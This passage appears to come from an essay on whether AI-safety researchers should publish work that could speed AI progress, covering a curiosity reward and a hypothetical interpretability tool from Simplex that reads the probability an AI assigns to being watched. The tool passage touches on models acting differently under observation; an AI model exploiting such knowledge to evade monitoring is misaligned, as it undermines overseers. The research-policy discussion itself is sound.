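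**The curiosity reward.** A third researcher finds a reward that makes an agent enjoy resolving its own confusion, and the agent learns twice as fast. Byrnes named curiosity as an exception to his rule, but he didn't say how large a gain in learning would be too large. Reinforcement learning researchers have published curiosity rewards for years, so withholding a new one could achieve something only if it were much better than those.

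Byrnes's own plans make this harder. The honest adviser he described in July 2026 would develop its honesty from an innate delight in understanding things. A reward that produced this delight could therefore advance safety and also make AGI arrive sooner. Under his original test, Byrnes considers only whether a result would make AI more capable, so he has no way to weigh one effect against the other. Under MIRI's test, staff could point to the specific benefit for honesty and release the reward without estimating how much it would speed up AGI.

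Suppose Simplex's methods improve until a company can look inside an AI and read the probability the AI assigns to being watched. The tool for doing this is neither a reward function nor a learning algorithm, so it falls outside both of Byrnes's groups. It would be most useful for safety if every developer had it, and inspectors could hardly rely on a secret tool that no one outside the company had tested.

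The theory behind the tool might be riskier to publish than the tool, because the theory could also help engineers design systems that learn faster. Simplex could release the software and withhold part of the theory, but other researchers would then find it harder to tell when the software was wrong. So far Simplex has published its theory along with its experiments. That is probably right while its best results come from small networks and artificial sequences, but Astera hasn't announced how much the methods would have to improve before anyone reconsidered publishing the theory.
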